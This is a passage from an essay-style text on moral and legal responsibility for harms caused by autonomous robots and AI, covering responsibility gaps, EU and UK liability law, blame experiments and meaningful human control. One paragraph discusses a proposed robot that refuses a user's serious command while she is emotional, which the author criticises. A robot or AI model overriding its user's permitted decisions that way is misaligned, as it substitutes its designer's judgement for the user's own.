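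### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias describes only one gap of several. They distinguish four forms of responsibility and hold that AI can open a gap in each. Invented examples from the care home show how they differ:

- *Culpability* is blame for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control. If a robot gives a double dose because a supplier's software, a maker's update and a nurse's setting interacted badly, each person may have a genuine excuse.
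- *Moral accountability* is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. A nurse who follows the robot's advice to skip a tablet, and does not know what the advice was based on, cannot properly explain her decision to the resident.
- *Public accountability* is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a forum that can question them. A council may be unable to do so if it allots hours of care with a private firm's secret software.
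- *Active responsibility* is the duty to prevent harm and promote goals that society shares. It fails if an engineer sincerely believes that residents' privacy is somebody else's job.

Matthias's argument concerns culpability, and even a culpability gap can arise without a machine that learns. Large organisations produce one whenever so many people contribute to a decision that none is clearly at fault, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. A robot with fixed rules and 30 suppliers could therefore leave a wider gap than a learning robot that one small firm builds, trains and operates. If so, the size of the gap depends at least as much on how people organise the work as on how adaptive the robot is.

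Some philosophers think the gap does little harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges occasionally collapse although nobody was culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would treat robots the same way, provided that engineers keep the failure rate as low as is technically feasible and that the risks to each person are fair. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for a learning system, and that leaving the standard to engineers would let a profession judge its own members.

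Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also doubt that one technical or legal remedy will be enough. Software that explains itself helps little if the explanation arrives months later and only specialists can follow it. It isn't always necessary either, because a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for the deaths it causes, even if nobody can explain its behaviour. This reverses Matthias's reasoning, since knowing that a machine is unpredictable bears on whether to use it. New compensation rules pay victims but may do nothing to make engineers more careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want meaningful human control to cover all four gaps.

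### Supervisors as senior partners

Some philosophers have replied to Matthias that robots don't act independently enough to create many responsibility gaps. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) accepts that a self-driving car is a fairly sophisticated agent, because it pursues a goal, responds to its surroundings and follows traffic rules. However, people choose its destination, write its rules and can stop it or change its software. Nyholm concludes that the car collaborates with people who have authority over it.

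Nyholm compares a robot supervised by people to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult planned the robbery and would step in if necessary. We hold the adult responsible. In the same way, a robot can do nearly all of a job without reducing the responsibility of the people in charge. Most scales of autonomy measure how much of the work a machine does, so if Nyholm is right, we can infer little about blame from a high rating.

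Nyholm also denies that unpredictability alone creates a responsibility gap. Someone who chooses to use a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, even though nobody could have predicted that harm. He thinks human responsibility can be in doubt only if the machine has significant autonomy or agency.

For Nyholm, the hard question is which people are most responsible. In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some responsibility. In May that year, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the car. Tesla said its customer was always in control and responsible. Nyholm suggests asking who was supervising the car, who could have stopped it, whose preferences it followed, who was best placed to watch it, and who broadly understood how it worked.

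For a car like the Tesla, these questions can have different answers. The driver was supervising and could have braked, but the company knew much more about what the sensors would miss. Nyholm finds it reasonable to hold a driver responsible who actively supervises the car and would take over if needed. But studies of handovers show that people are poor at this kind of supervision, so a driver may have authority over a car without being able to use it in time. In the bank robbery, by contrast, the adult can actually stop the child. Nyholm accepts that responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of a robot altogether, but he says less about people who formally keep control but can't exercise it.

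### Harm that nobody foresaw

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, addresses the cases that best fit Matthias's argument. In one, a well-run care home uses robots that help residents stand up, adapting their speed and pressure to each person. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists. The developers had worked with physical therapists, and the manager had introduced the technology carefully.

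Porter accepts that neither of them had enough knowledge or control at the moment of the injury. But they had earlier decided to delegate the lifting to a machine, and Porter traces responsibility back to that decision. Porter assigns it both to those who put the robot to work in the home and to those who designed and approved it for such work.

Tracing settles only whether the harm is attributable to someone, meaning that we may morally assess them for it. Whether they also deserve blame depends on the decision to delegate. They are blameworthy if they were negligent or, on Porter's strict standard, if they left moral values out of their risk assessment and the robot's purpose did not justify the risk. If the robots spare residents pain and staff injuries, the manager may be answerable to Tom without being blameworthy. He would owe Tom an explanation and probably an apology, but Tom would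 have no grounds for resentment.

This separates two things that Matthias's argument treats as one, and explains why a decent manager would feel that Tom's injury was his concern even though he had done nothing wrong. A critic could object that it makes responsibility depend on luck. Suppose 100 homes buy the same robot after equally careful checks, and one resident is hurt. Only one manager has an injury to answer for, although all 100 made the same decision. Nyholm describes a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that avoids this problem for self-driving cars by making all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. That is fairer to the manager, but Tom may still want to hear from him, since he put the robot in Tom's room.

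Porter describes machine autonomy as independence from direct intervention, continuous oversight and explicit instruction. As any of these kinds of independence increases, it becomes harder to show that someone had control when the harm occurred. But someone still made the earlier decision to delegate, and people have more reason to think carefully before making that decision when a robot is more adaptive.

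### Whether a robot could be responsible

If people did lose responsibility, a robot could take it on only if it met the conditions for being responsible. Many philosophers argue that robots lack some necessary capacity, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer punishment. Engineers can always reply that a later model will have the missing capacity.

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, avoid this reply by supposing that engineers could build a robot that has emotions, exercises self-control and reflects critically on its values. They argue that the robot might still not be responsible, because of how it came to have those capacities. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's example of two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann works 12 hours a day because she values philosophy above other things. Beth has different priorities until their dean has her secretly brainwashed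 into having Ann's values. Afterwards the two have the same priorities and would defend them equally well on reflection, but only Ann is autonomous, because Beth's values are not authentically hers.

Hakli and Mäkelä hold that a robot is in Beth's position. Learning does not free it, because without some built-in objective it would do nothing, including learn. In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward that people specify and the robot cannot give up. The same would apply to a robot at the top of the learning ladder, because a programmer would have given it its curiosity. On this view, no amount of adaptiveness makes a robot more responsible.

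The obvious objection is that people do not choose their first motives either. Ann got hers from her genes and parents. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that responsibility depends on the kind of influence, and that engineering resembles brainwashing more than upbringing. But they also say that the source of the influence need not be an agent, which makes it hard to see why a robot's built-in reward undermines its responsibility while a person's inborn fear of pain does not. Beth's case also differs from a new robot's because she lost values that she had worked out for herself, and the robot has none to lose. Their argument gives a reason to doubt that a well-designed robot would be responsible, but does not prove that it would not be.

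Another argument uses the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of control. Battaglia (2026) explains in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* that, on this theory, people are responsible for an action if they have *guidance control* over it. The process that produces the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, including moral ones, and it must be the person's own, in the sense that they have taken responsibility for acting on it. A nurse who skips a tablet because the resident looks unwell usually meets both conditions. She would have acted differently given a good enough reason, and she accepts that the decision was hers.

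A robot can respond very sensitively to its surroundings and still fail both conditions. The care robot withholds a tablet when its timer shows that less than four hours have passed, but it does not recognise the resident's safety as a reason. It also cannot take responsibility for its way of deciding. Battaglia connects this with the view that responsibility belongs to relationships in which people demand reasons from one another and accept or reject the answers. She argues that machines take no part in such exchanges and cannot bear responsibility however advanced they become.

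Her conclusion holds for present robots, but "however advanced" goes beyond the argument. Responsiveness to reasons comes in degrees, and Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions don't rule out a machine that could one day meet them. Porter thinks a future system that learned to act out of concern for others might bear a small share of responsibility. The arguments all imply that present robots cannot take the blame, so if their users and makers escape it too, nobody bears it.

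### The European Parliament's sliding scale

Lawmakers have tried to base degrees of liability directly on degrees of autonomy. The most ambitious attempt was the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation. Parliament adopted it on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions.

Paragraph 56 says that, once lawyers have identified the people ultimately responsible, their liability should be proportional to the instructions they gave the robot and to its degree of autonomy. The trainer's responsibility should therefore increase "the greater a robot's learning capability or autonomy, and the longer a robot's training". It adds that, at least for now, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

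Part of this makes sense. Someone who spends months teaching a robot to lift patients has more influence on how it lifts than someone who only switches it on. But the paragraph also includes a warning against confusing trained skills with skills the robot picked up by itself. The more a robot learns by itself, the smaller the part of its behavior that the trainer taught it, yet the rule makes the trainer responsible for more. A better reason for the rule would be that anyone who releases a highly adaptive robot takes a larger risk, but that applies at least as well to the manufacturer, who decided how much the robot could learn.

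According to the resolution's preamble, the more autonomous robots are, the less they can count as simple tools in the hands of the manufacturer, owner or user. This conflicts with paragraph 56, where greater autonomy ties people more closely to the robot. Under strict proportion, a trainer's share of liability could also exceed 100 per cent. If 100 hours of training gave a trainer 10 per cent of the liability, 2,000 hours would give 200 per cent. A court would also need a unit of autonomy, but the resolution states only that the degree depends on how sophisticated the designers planned the robot's interaction with its environment to be.

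In other paragraphs, Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. The last idea attracted the most criticism, including a 2018 open letter signed by more than 150 specialists in AI, law and ethics. The British research councils had already insisted in their principles that some person must be legally responsible for every robot. In an October 2020 resolution, Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

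### EU liability law since 2017

The Commission never adopted the sliding scale or electronic personhood. In 2022 it proposed a directive on AI liability that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The main change came through product law. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products.

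Under both sets of rules, an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive counts software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Unexpected learned behaviour, which Matthias treated as the manufacturer's excuse, is therefore not an excuse under the directive. A court may also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

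Some harm still falls outside the directive. In many countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. The rules cover injury, damage to property and lost data, so the child whom the robot dog ran into could claim compensation, but the executive who missed his meeting could not. A manufacturer can owe compensation without having done anything blameworthy, so under product liability someone may have to pay for harm even when no one is to blame for it. The directive does not tie the amount of compensation to the robot's degree of autonomy.

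### Whom people blame

Experiments can show how people assign blame, but not whom they ought to blame. *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), by Kim and Hinds, described a two-by-two experiment that varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People who worked with the more autonomous robot gave it more of the credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and other participants. When the robot explained itself, people blamed other participants less, but did not blame the robot any less.

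Furlough, Stokes and Gillan found a similar pattern in *Attributing Blame to Robots* (2021). Participants read about teams of people and robots that had failed at a task, and divided the blame among the human, the robot and the circumstances. They blamed the robot almost as much as the human when it was autonomous, but only slightly more than the circumstances when it was not. Participants could not choose to blame the manufacturer, so some may have blamed "the robot" when they meant its makers.

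People therefore tend to shift blame towards a robot when they think it is autonomous. This does not support the idea that responsibility moves with autonomy, though it makes the idea seem natural. People also get angry at printers, which cannot be responsible for anything. If the robot cannot be responsible either, blaming it lets the people behind it avoid blame.

When a person and a machine share control, the pattern can reverse. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than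 when it alone made one. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would go too easy on the makers of faulty systems and recommended that legislators set the standards instead.

Later studies suggest that blame depends largely on whether a person in the car shared control of it. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado compared automated cars with human drivers, without shared control, and found that people blamed the automated cars more, however difficult the situation was. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers and colleagues returned to partly automated cars, in which the driver has to take over at once if the system fails. Their participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver.

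These studies mostly asked about hypothetical cases, and people may judge differently after a real death or as jurors who have heard weeks of evidence. Still, the result from Beckers and colleagues is the most troubling for anyone who accepts that responsibility requires control, because participants saw that control was missing and barely adjusted the blame.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like the driver's a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her cases include the accidents at Three Mile Island and on Air France Flight 447, after which the public focused on operators who had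 struggled with confusing machines.

In a more recent example, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while driving itself with an employee on board to supervise. The car had not correctly identified the pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the case as one in which the legal process relied on too narrow an idea of control.

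The employee was partly at fault. US investigators found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the journey, when her job was to watch the road. They also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention. Elish's idea applies to guilty people as well as innocent ones, because it describes how the person nearest the machine takes much more of the blame than their share of control would justify.

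A responsibility gap, which leaves nobody to blame, is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, which puts too much blame on the wrong person. The two failures can also reinforce each other. When victims want someone to answer for a death and the company's part in it is hard to trace, they may blame the operator, who is the easiest person to find.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Courts sometimes have to quantify these judgments. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it, with his foot on the accelerator. Autopilot was a level 2 system, so he should have been supervising it throughout. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use it on unsuitable roads and had encouraged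 them to trust it too much.

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the responsibility on the driver and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was

0.33 × 129 = 42.57 million dollars.

The driver's share was $86.43 million, but he had settled with the victims and was not a defendant. Florida law does not generally make one wrongdoer pay another's share, so Tesla did not owe that part. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought its total to $242.57 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

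The jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the fault by comparing the driver's inattention with the company's decisions about design and warnings, not by measuring how autonomous the car was. If Tesla had sold the same software with a camera that detected when drivers looked away, its share might well have been lower, though the car would have driven itself just as much. The percentage also determined less than a fifth of what Tesla had to pay, because punitive damages punish a company's conduct and do not depend on its share of the fault.

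Courts applying EU product law would use the percentage differently, because a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink when someone else also contributed to the harm. A manufacturer in Tesla's position in the EU could have faced a claim for the full compensation and then tried to recover part of it from the driver. Dividing responsibility between wrongdoers is separate from deciding what the victim receives, and the European Parliament did not make clear which it meant by proportional liability.

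### The UK's legal threshold

For some purposes, the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces case-by-case percentages with a threshold. A car passes the Act's self-driving test if it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government must set safety principles that aim for these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

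Once the authorities have approved a car, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives itself. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot commit offences such as dangerous driving while the car is driving itself. The user must still insure the car and respond if it signals them to take over. If they ignore the signal, they become responsible for the driving again once the time allowed runs out. Anyone the car injures while it is driving itself can claim from its insurer under an earlier Act of 2018, and the insurer can then claim against the manufacturer.

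The Act applies a yes-or-no rule to a matter of degree, as the law does with the voting age. Monitoring and safety both vary continuously, but drivers need to know before setting off whether they may stop watching the road, and a jury would assign percentages of responsibility only years later. The immunity also keeps users out of the moral crumple zone in the cases where blaming them would be least fair.

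The drawback is that responsibility shifts abruptly at the threshold. Two cars might each drive themselves without trouble for 99 per cent of a journey. If one needs someone to watch the road throughout, its driver remains criminally responsible for the driving, even in the seconds after a sudden failure, while the user of a car that needs no monitoring may read a newspaper. A manufacturer could exploit this difference by selling a very capable car as driver assistance and leaving the legal risk with its customers. The Act therefore makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself unmonitored.

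## What robot autonomy does to human agency

Someone who reads a newspaper while her car drives itself has given up many small decisions about lanes and speed, but gained an hour to read. Whether this reduces her agency (her capacity to form her own aims, act on them and affect what happens) depends on what she wanted from the journey. She has more agency than before if she wanted to read, but less if she loves driving and her employer has replaced her old car with one that allows no manual control.

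### The trade-off view

People often treat machine autonomy and human autonomy as zero-sum. In *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, Formosa (2021) finds this view in work by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, who worry that human autonomy may suffer as people hand more decisions to machines. Corti, a program that analyses emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, seems to fit this view. When it only advises, a human operator decides whether to send an ambulance. If it sent ambulances itself, the operator would lose that decision to the program.

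The sum is right for that decision, but it does not mean that the operator has become less autonomous as a person. Operational and personal autonomy cannot be measured in the same unit, and her capacity to govern her own life does not depend on how many ambulances she sends. She may miss using her judgement at work, or be glad to have time to calm the caller.

In one of Formosa's examples, an elderly woman called Sally cannot move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads a novel. If a robot can find its own way to the kitchen without stepping on the cat, she can have the tea and keep reading. If the robot moved only by remote control, Sally would decide every turn it took but would have to put the book down, so the extra control over the robot would leave her with less control over how she spends her afternoon.

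Sally's case shows that human and robot autonomy can increase together. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, also rejects an either-or view, arguing that it distracts from how machines change people's relations with the world and one another. But Sally's case is easy because she chose the tea, the robot chose only the route, and the example leaves out anyone who used to bring her tea and stay to talk.

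### Formosa's conditions

For Formosa, personal autonomy requires skills, such as reflecting critically on one's values, and attitudes, such as trust in one's own judgement. The values a person acts on must be her own and not the result of manipulation or oppression. She also needs worthwhile options. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit whose only choices are whether to eat, sleep or scratch his left ear now or a little later. This man has little autonomy, however well he reflects on his choices.

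Social robots interact with people through speech, gaze and gesture. Formosa lists three ways they can support these parts of autonomy and five ways they can damage them.

| Part of autonomy | A robot can support it by | A robot can damage it by |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable ends | Doing chores so that the person can pursue what matters more to her | Taking over important decisions, or the part of an activity that gives it value |
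| Skills and self-trust | Freeing time to practise, or encouraging her | Making her so reliant that she stops practising |
| Authentic choices | Prompting her to reflect and giving her relevant information | Steering her by influences that bypass reflection |
| Security | | Making her autonomy more vulnerable, for example to a firm that could end the service |
| Respect | | Acting without the consent it should have sought |

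How much choice the user has also matters. A robot might advise on clothes only when asked (*opt in*), call an ambulance after a fall unless the user stops it within ten seconds (*opt out*), or send its location to the manufacturer without any way for the user to prevent it (*no way out*). In practice, these arrangements can differ less than their definitions suggest, because people tend to follow a machine's advice uncritically.

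Formosa holds that handing over an important decision to a robot reduces a person's autonomy somewhat, even if they choose to do it. A parent who lets a robot pick a child's school has less control over a significant part of life, even if the robot chooses well. This is debatable, because on Harry Frankfurt's theory, which Formosa discusses, people act autonomously when they act on desires they want to have. A parent who has thought carefully about delegating, and wants to do so, seems to meet that test. The loss of autonomy is clearer if the parent cannot take the decision back, or has delegated so many decisions that she no longer knows what she would choose.

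The conditions also depend on which decisions count as important. In another example, a robot selects a businessman's shirt and tie so that he can read documents before a meeting. He finds choosing clothes a nuisance, but for someone else it may be an important form of self-expression. A manufacturer cannot decide for all its customers which choices matter, so the robot would have to ask, or at least make it easy for users to take a task back.

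Formosa proposes supporting authentic choice with a robot that detects when its user is overcome by emotion and refuses a serious command until she has calmed down. This might stop her doing something she would regret, but it could easily make her choice less authentic. She might be angry for a good reason, and the robot would be replacing her view of good reasoning with its designer's. It would be safer for the robot to ask whether she is sure and then obey, unless the command endangered somebody.

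### What care robots change

Care homes are a severe test of these conditions because residents already depend on others for much of what they do. According to research that Reinmund and colleagues cite, social robots could make residents feel more autonomous by reducing their dependence on staff and helping them keep in touch with family and friends over video.

The evidence that residents would feel more autonomous is indirect. Reinmund and Formosa both cite Pirhonen and colleagues (2020), who used observations of life in an assisted-living facility and published research on robots to consider what robots could do there. Pirhonen and colleagues did not introduce a robot and measure what changed.

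Robots can also provide video calls with little operational autonomy. A relative in another city can drive a simple telepresence robot, roughly a screen on wheels, into a resident's room. The resident's autonomy then depends on whether she can refuse the call or send the robot out. If she can't, the robot lets people visit her whether or not she wants them to.

A robot that makes residents less dependent on staff can also leave them with less company. Suppose a resident needs help six times a day and waits ten minutes each time, and the carer who comes talks with her for five minutes. A robot that arrives within a minute saves her at least 54 minutes of waiting a day, but she may lose 30 minutes of conversation. She might be happy with this if she has a busy social life, but very unhappy if the carers are the only people she talks to. The home could prevent the loss by having staff spend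 the time they save visiting residents, but it could instead employ fewer staff.

Trials of care robots have mostly measured users' mood and behaviour, not their autonomy. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017), Moyle and colleagues studied PARO, a furry robotic seal that responds to touch and sound. They randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to PARO, the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or usual care. Residents given a seal spent 15 minutes with it three times a week for ten weeks. PARO improved mood and agitation more than usual care did, but it outperformed the switched-off seal only in how much residents engaged with it. Much of the benefit therefore came from having something soft to hold rather than from the robot's responses.

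Formosa cites a 2019 review by Pu and colleagues that found few high-quality studies but some signs that social robots reduce agitation, anxiety and loneliness in older people. Someone who is less anxious may find it easier to trust her own judgement, as Formosa suggests, but she could also be calmer because she has stopped asking for things. To tell the difference, researchers would need to record what residents choose and whether they get it.

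Critics object that a robot offers an illusory relationship and may manipulate residents emotionally. This risk is hard to separate from the benefit. Formosa suggests that a robot might foster a person's self-esteem by helping her without being asked, because it would then seem to value her and her aims. This would work partly because people attribute states of mind to robots. He cites an experiment in which social rejection by a robot lowered people's self-esteem. A robot that can raise a resident's confidence by appearing to like her can presumably also get her to take a tablet or buy an upgrade by appearing disappointed. The maker's incentives therefore matter as much as the robot's manner. Telling residents that the robot is a machine helps, but people with dementia may not remember.

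A less obvious danger is that people lose skills. A resident who can make tea slowly may stop trying once a robot makes it quickly, and soon be unable to. Carers' skills may decline as well. The clearest figures come from medical software, not robots. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients they examined without it afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

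A robot could help a resident keep her skills by doing less for her. It might carry the kettle but let her choose the tea and pour the milk, doing more only on days when her hands shook. This is variable autonomy with an unusual aim, since the robot would leave her tasks that it could do faster alone.

### Tracking and tracing

People can keep control of a robot without supervising its every movement. The term *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep such control but had no detailed account of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having someone in the loop is not enough, because a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little.

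They start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for actions produced by a process that responds to reasons and is their own. They then treat the machine as part of that process, which gives two conditions for responsibility.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to people's relevant moral reasons. They take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that to know something, a person must have a belief that would have been different if the facts had been different. Applied to a weapon that must detect children near a target, the condition on facts has two parts:

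- If children were present, the system would register them.
- If no children were present, it would not register any.

The system's behaviour must also vary with people's reasons. If a commander had good reason to call off an attack, the weapon would have to stop.

Good results are not enough for tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image program trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well, but most of the wolf photographs showed snow, and the program was responding to the snow. It was therefore not tracking the difference between the animals, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

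*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon that fails this condition because no individual meets both requirements. Its programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

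A hypothetical care robot shows how a system can pass tracking and fail tracing. The robot withholds sedatives from drowsy residents and gives them to alert ones, as the doctors want. It cannot judge drowsiness in someone with facial paralysis, but none of the home's current residents has this condition, so it would respond correctly in any situation that can arise among them. Its programmers know about the limitation but leave decisions about its use to the home. The manager accepts that families may hold her to account, but believes that the robot can read any face. If a new resident with facial paralysis arrives, nobody who feels responsible will know to keep the robot away from that resident.

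The opposite failure occurs when a robot's behaviour is traceable to a person but does not track what it should. Suppose an engineer discovers that the robot detects dim lighting rather than drowsiness, because her team filmed the examples of drowsiness in the evening, and she accepts that she is answerable for the effects.

### Why control can survive high autonomy

Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to be near the machine or to approve each action. Peter Asaro and others have argued that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree in principle, because they think people can exercise control beforehand through design, training and rules about where to use a system. But they did not think the weapons of 2018 could satisfy the tracking condition if left to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment,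 and they doubted that commanders understood such systems well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

Changing a machine's surroundings can also bring it under control. A self-driving vehicle that cannot interact safely with cyclists may still satisfy the tracking condition if it runs in a separate lane away from them. By the same reasoning, a robot that delivers tablets overnight without asking anyone may be under meaningful human control, while one that waits for a nurse's approval may not be if she approves every request without reading it. The robot that waits is less autonomous on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, which records who approves an action but not how well they understand it.

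Control in this sense does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They count both conditions as satisfied, because the weapon responds to the commander's own wrongful reasons and the commander is clearly responsible. This is hard to reconcile with their requirement that a system track the *relevant moral* reasons, since the law and the victims' interests are surely relevant. If a deployer's bad reasons are enough, a care home that sets its robot to ignore refusals would also have meaningful control over it.

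The conditions are also hard to verify, even though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system's responsiveness to be demonstrable. Tracking concerns what a robot *would* do in circumstances that may never have arisen. If 20 yes-or-no features of a situation matter, such as whether the resident is awake or has eaten, they can combine in

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

ways. At one test a minute, checking them all would take about two years without a break, and a robot that kept learning would have changed by then. Tracing depends partly on what people understand and feel answerable for, which a signed form does not prove.

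Testers can reduce the problem by restricting the robot's job. With only eight relevant features there are 256 combinations, and testing all of them once takes a little over four hours. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will have to set a threshold for how reliably a system must respond, so testers don't need to prove that tracking is perfect. But they must still know which features matter. For example, someone who had not thought of snow would not have tested the program on huskies in the snow.

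### Measuring the feeling of control

Psychologists call the feeling of causing events through one's own actions the *sense of agency*. This feeling matters for tracing as well as for comfort. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system may be outside meaningful human control if its commanders do not perceive its actions as their own, no matter how strictly the law holds them responsible.

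Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested how automation affects people's sense of control. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. The system always detected the conflict when another aircraft appeared on the flight path. The researchers varied whether the participant or the system then chose a new heading, entered it and engaged it.

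| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | System | Person | Person |
| Third | System | System | Person |
| Full | System | System | System |

A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. It appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the command, and participants estimated the delay. People usually perceive the delay between a movement and its effect as shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary, a phenomenon called *intentional binding*. Berberian and colleagues therefore took a longer estimate to mean a weaker sense of agency. After each block of nine trials, participants also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

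With each step up in automation, participants estimated longer intervals and gave lower ratings of their responsibility for the result. For the average participant, the correlation between estimates and ratings was −0.84. At the shortest delay, automation made no significant difference to the estimates.

The fully automatic level is the least informative, because participants had no button to press and judged the delay between a light and a sound. At the other three levels they pressed the same button, yet their estimates still differed. This suggests that the feeling of control comes partly from choosing and preparing an action, not only from carrying it out. The strong correlation does not show that both measures captured that feeling, because anything else that changed steadily with automation, such as how busy people were, would also have correlated with the ratings. People often underestimate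 time when they are busy.

In a review of this research, Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues call the measurement of agency controversial and separate implicit measures, such as perceived time intervals, from explicit ones, such as ratings. The main dispute is whether binding depends on intention. On a rival account, people's sense of time is imprecise, so they perceive any cause and its known effect as closer together than they are, even if the cause is a machine.

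*Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) tested this in virtual reality. Participants either pressed a virtual button or kept still and watched a virtual hand press it. When the researchers matched what people saw and felt in the two conditions, binding was equally strong in both. This is a serious problem for using perceived time alone to judge whether a pilot feels in control. It does not overturn the ratings Berberian and colleagues collected, which fell as automation increased, whatever binding measures.

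Later work with other tasks suggests that the feeling of control does not always decline steadily as a machine does more. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, asked people to steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. The computer either carried out every command or ignored mistaken ones. People performed better and felt more in control when it ignored their mistakes, even though it disregarded many of their commands.

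People can therefore feel more in control than they are. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli describes experiments at Lund University in which people chose the most attractive face and were then given one they had not chosen. Most did not notice and went on to explain a choice they had never made. Similarly, a wheelchair that corrected its user's steering without telling her might make her feel skilful. She might welcome the help on a narrow ramp, but she would overestimate how well she could steer if the software failed. Designers who want to protect human agency should check what people can actually change, as well as ask whether they feel in control.

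### Autonomy that people grant

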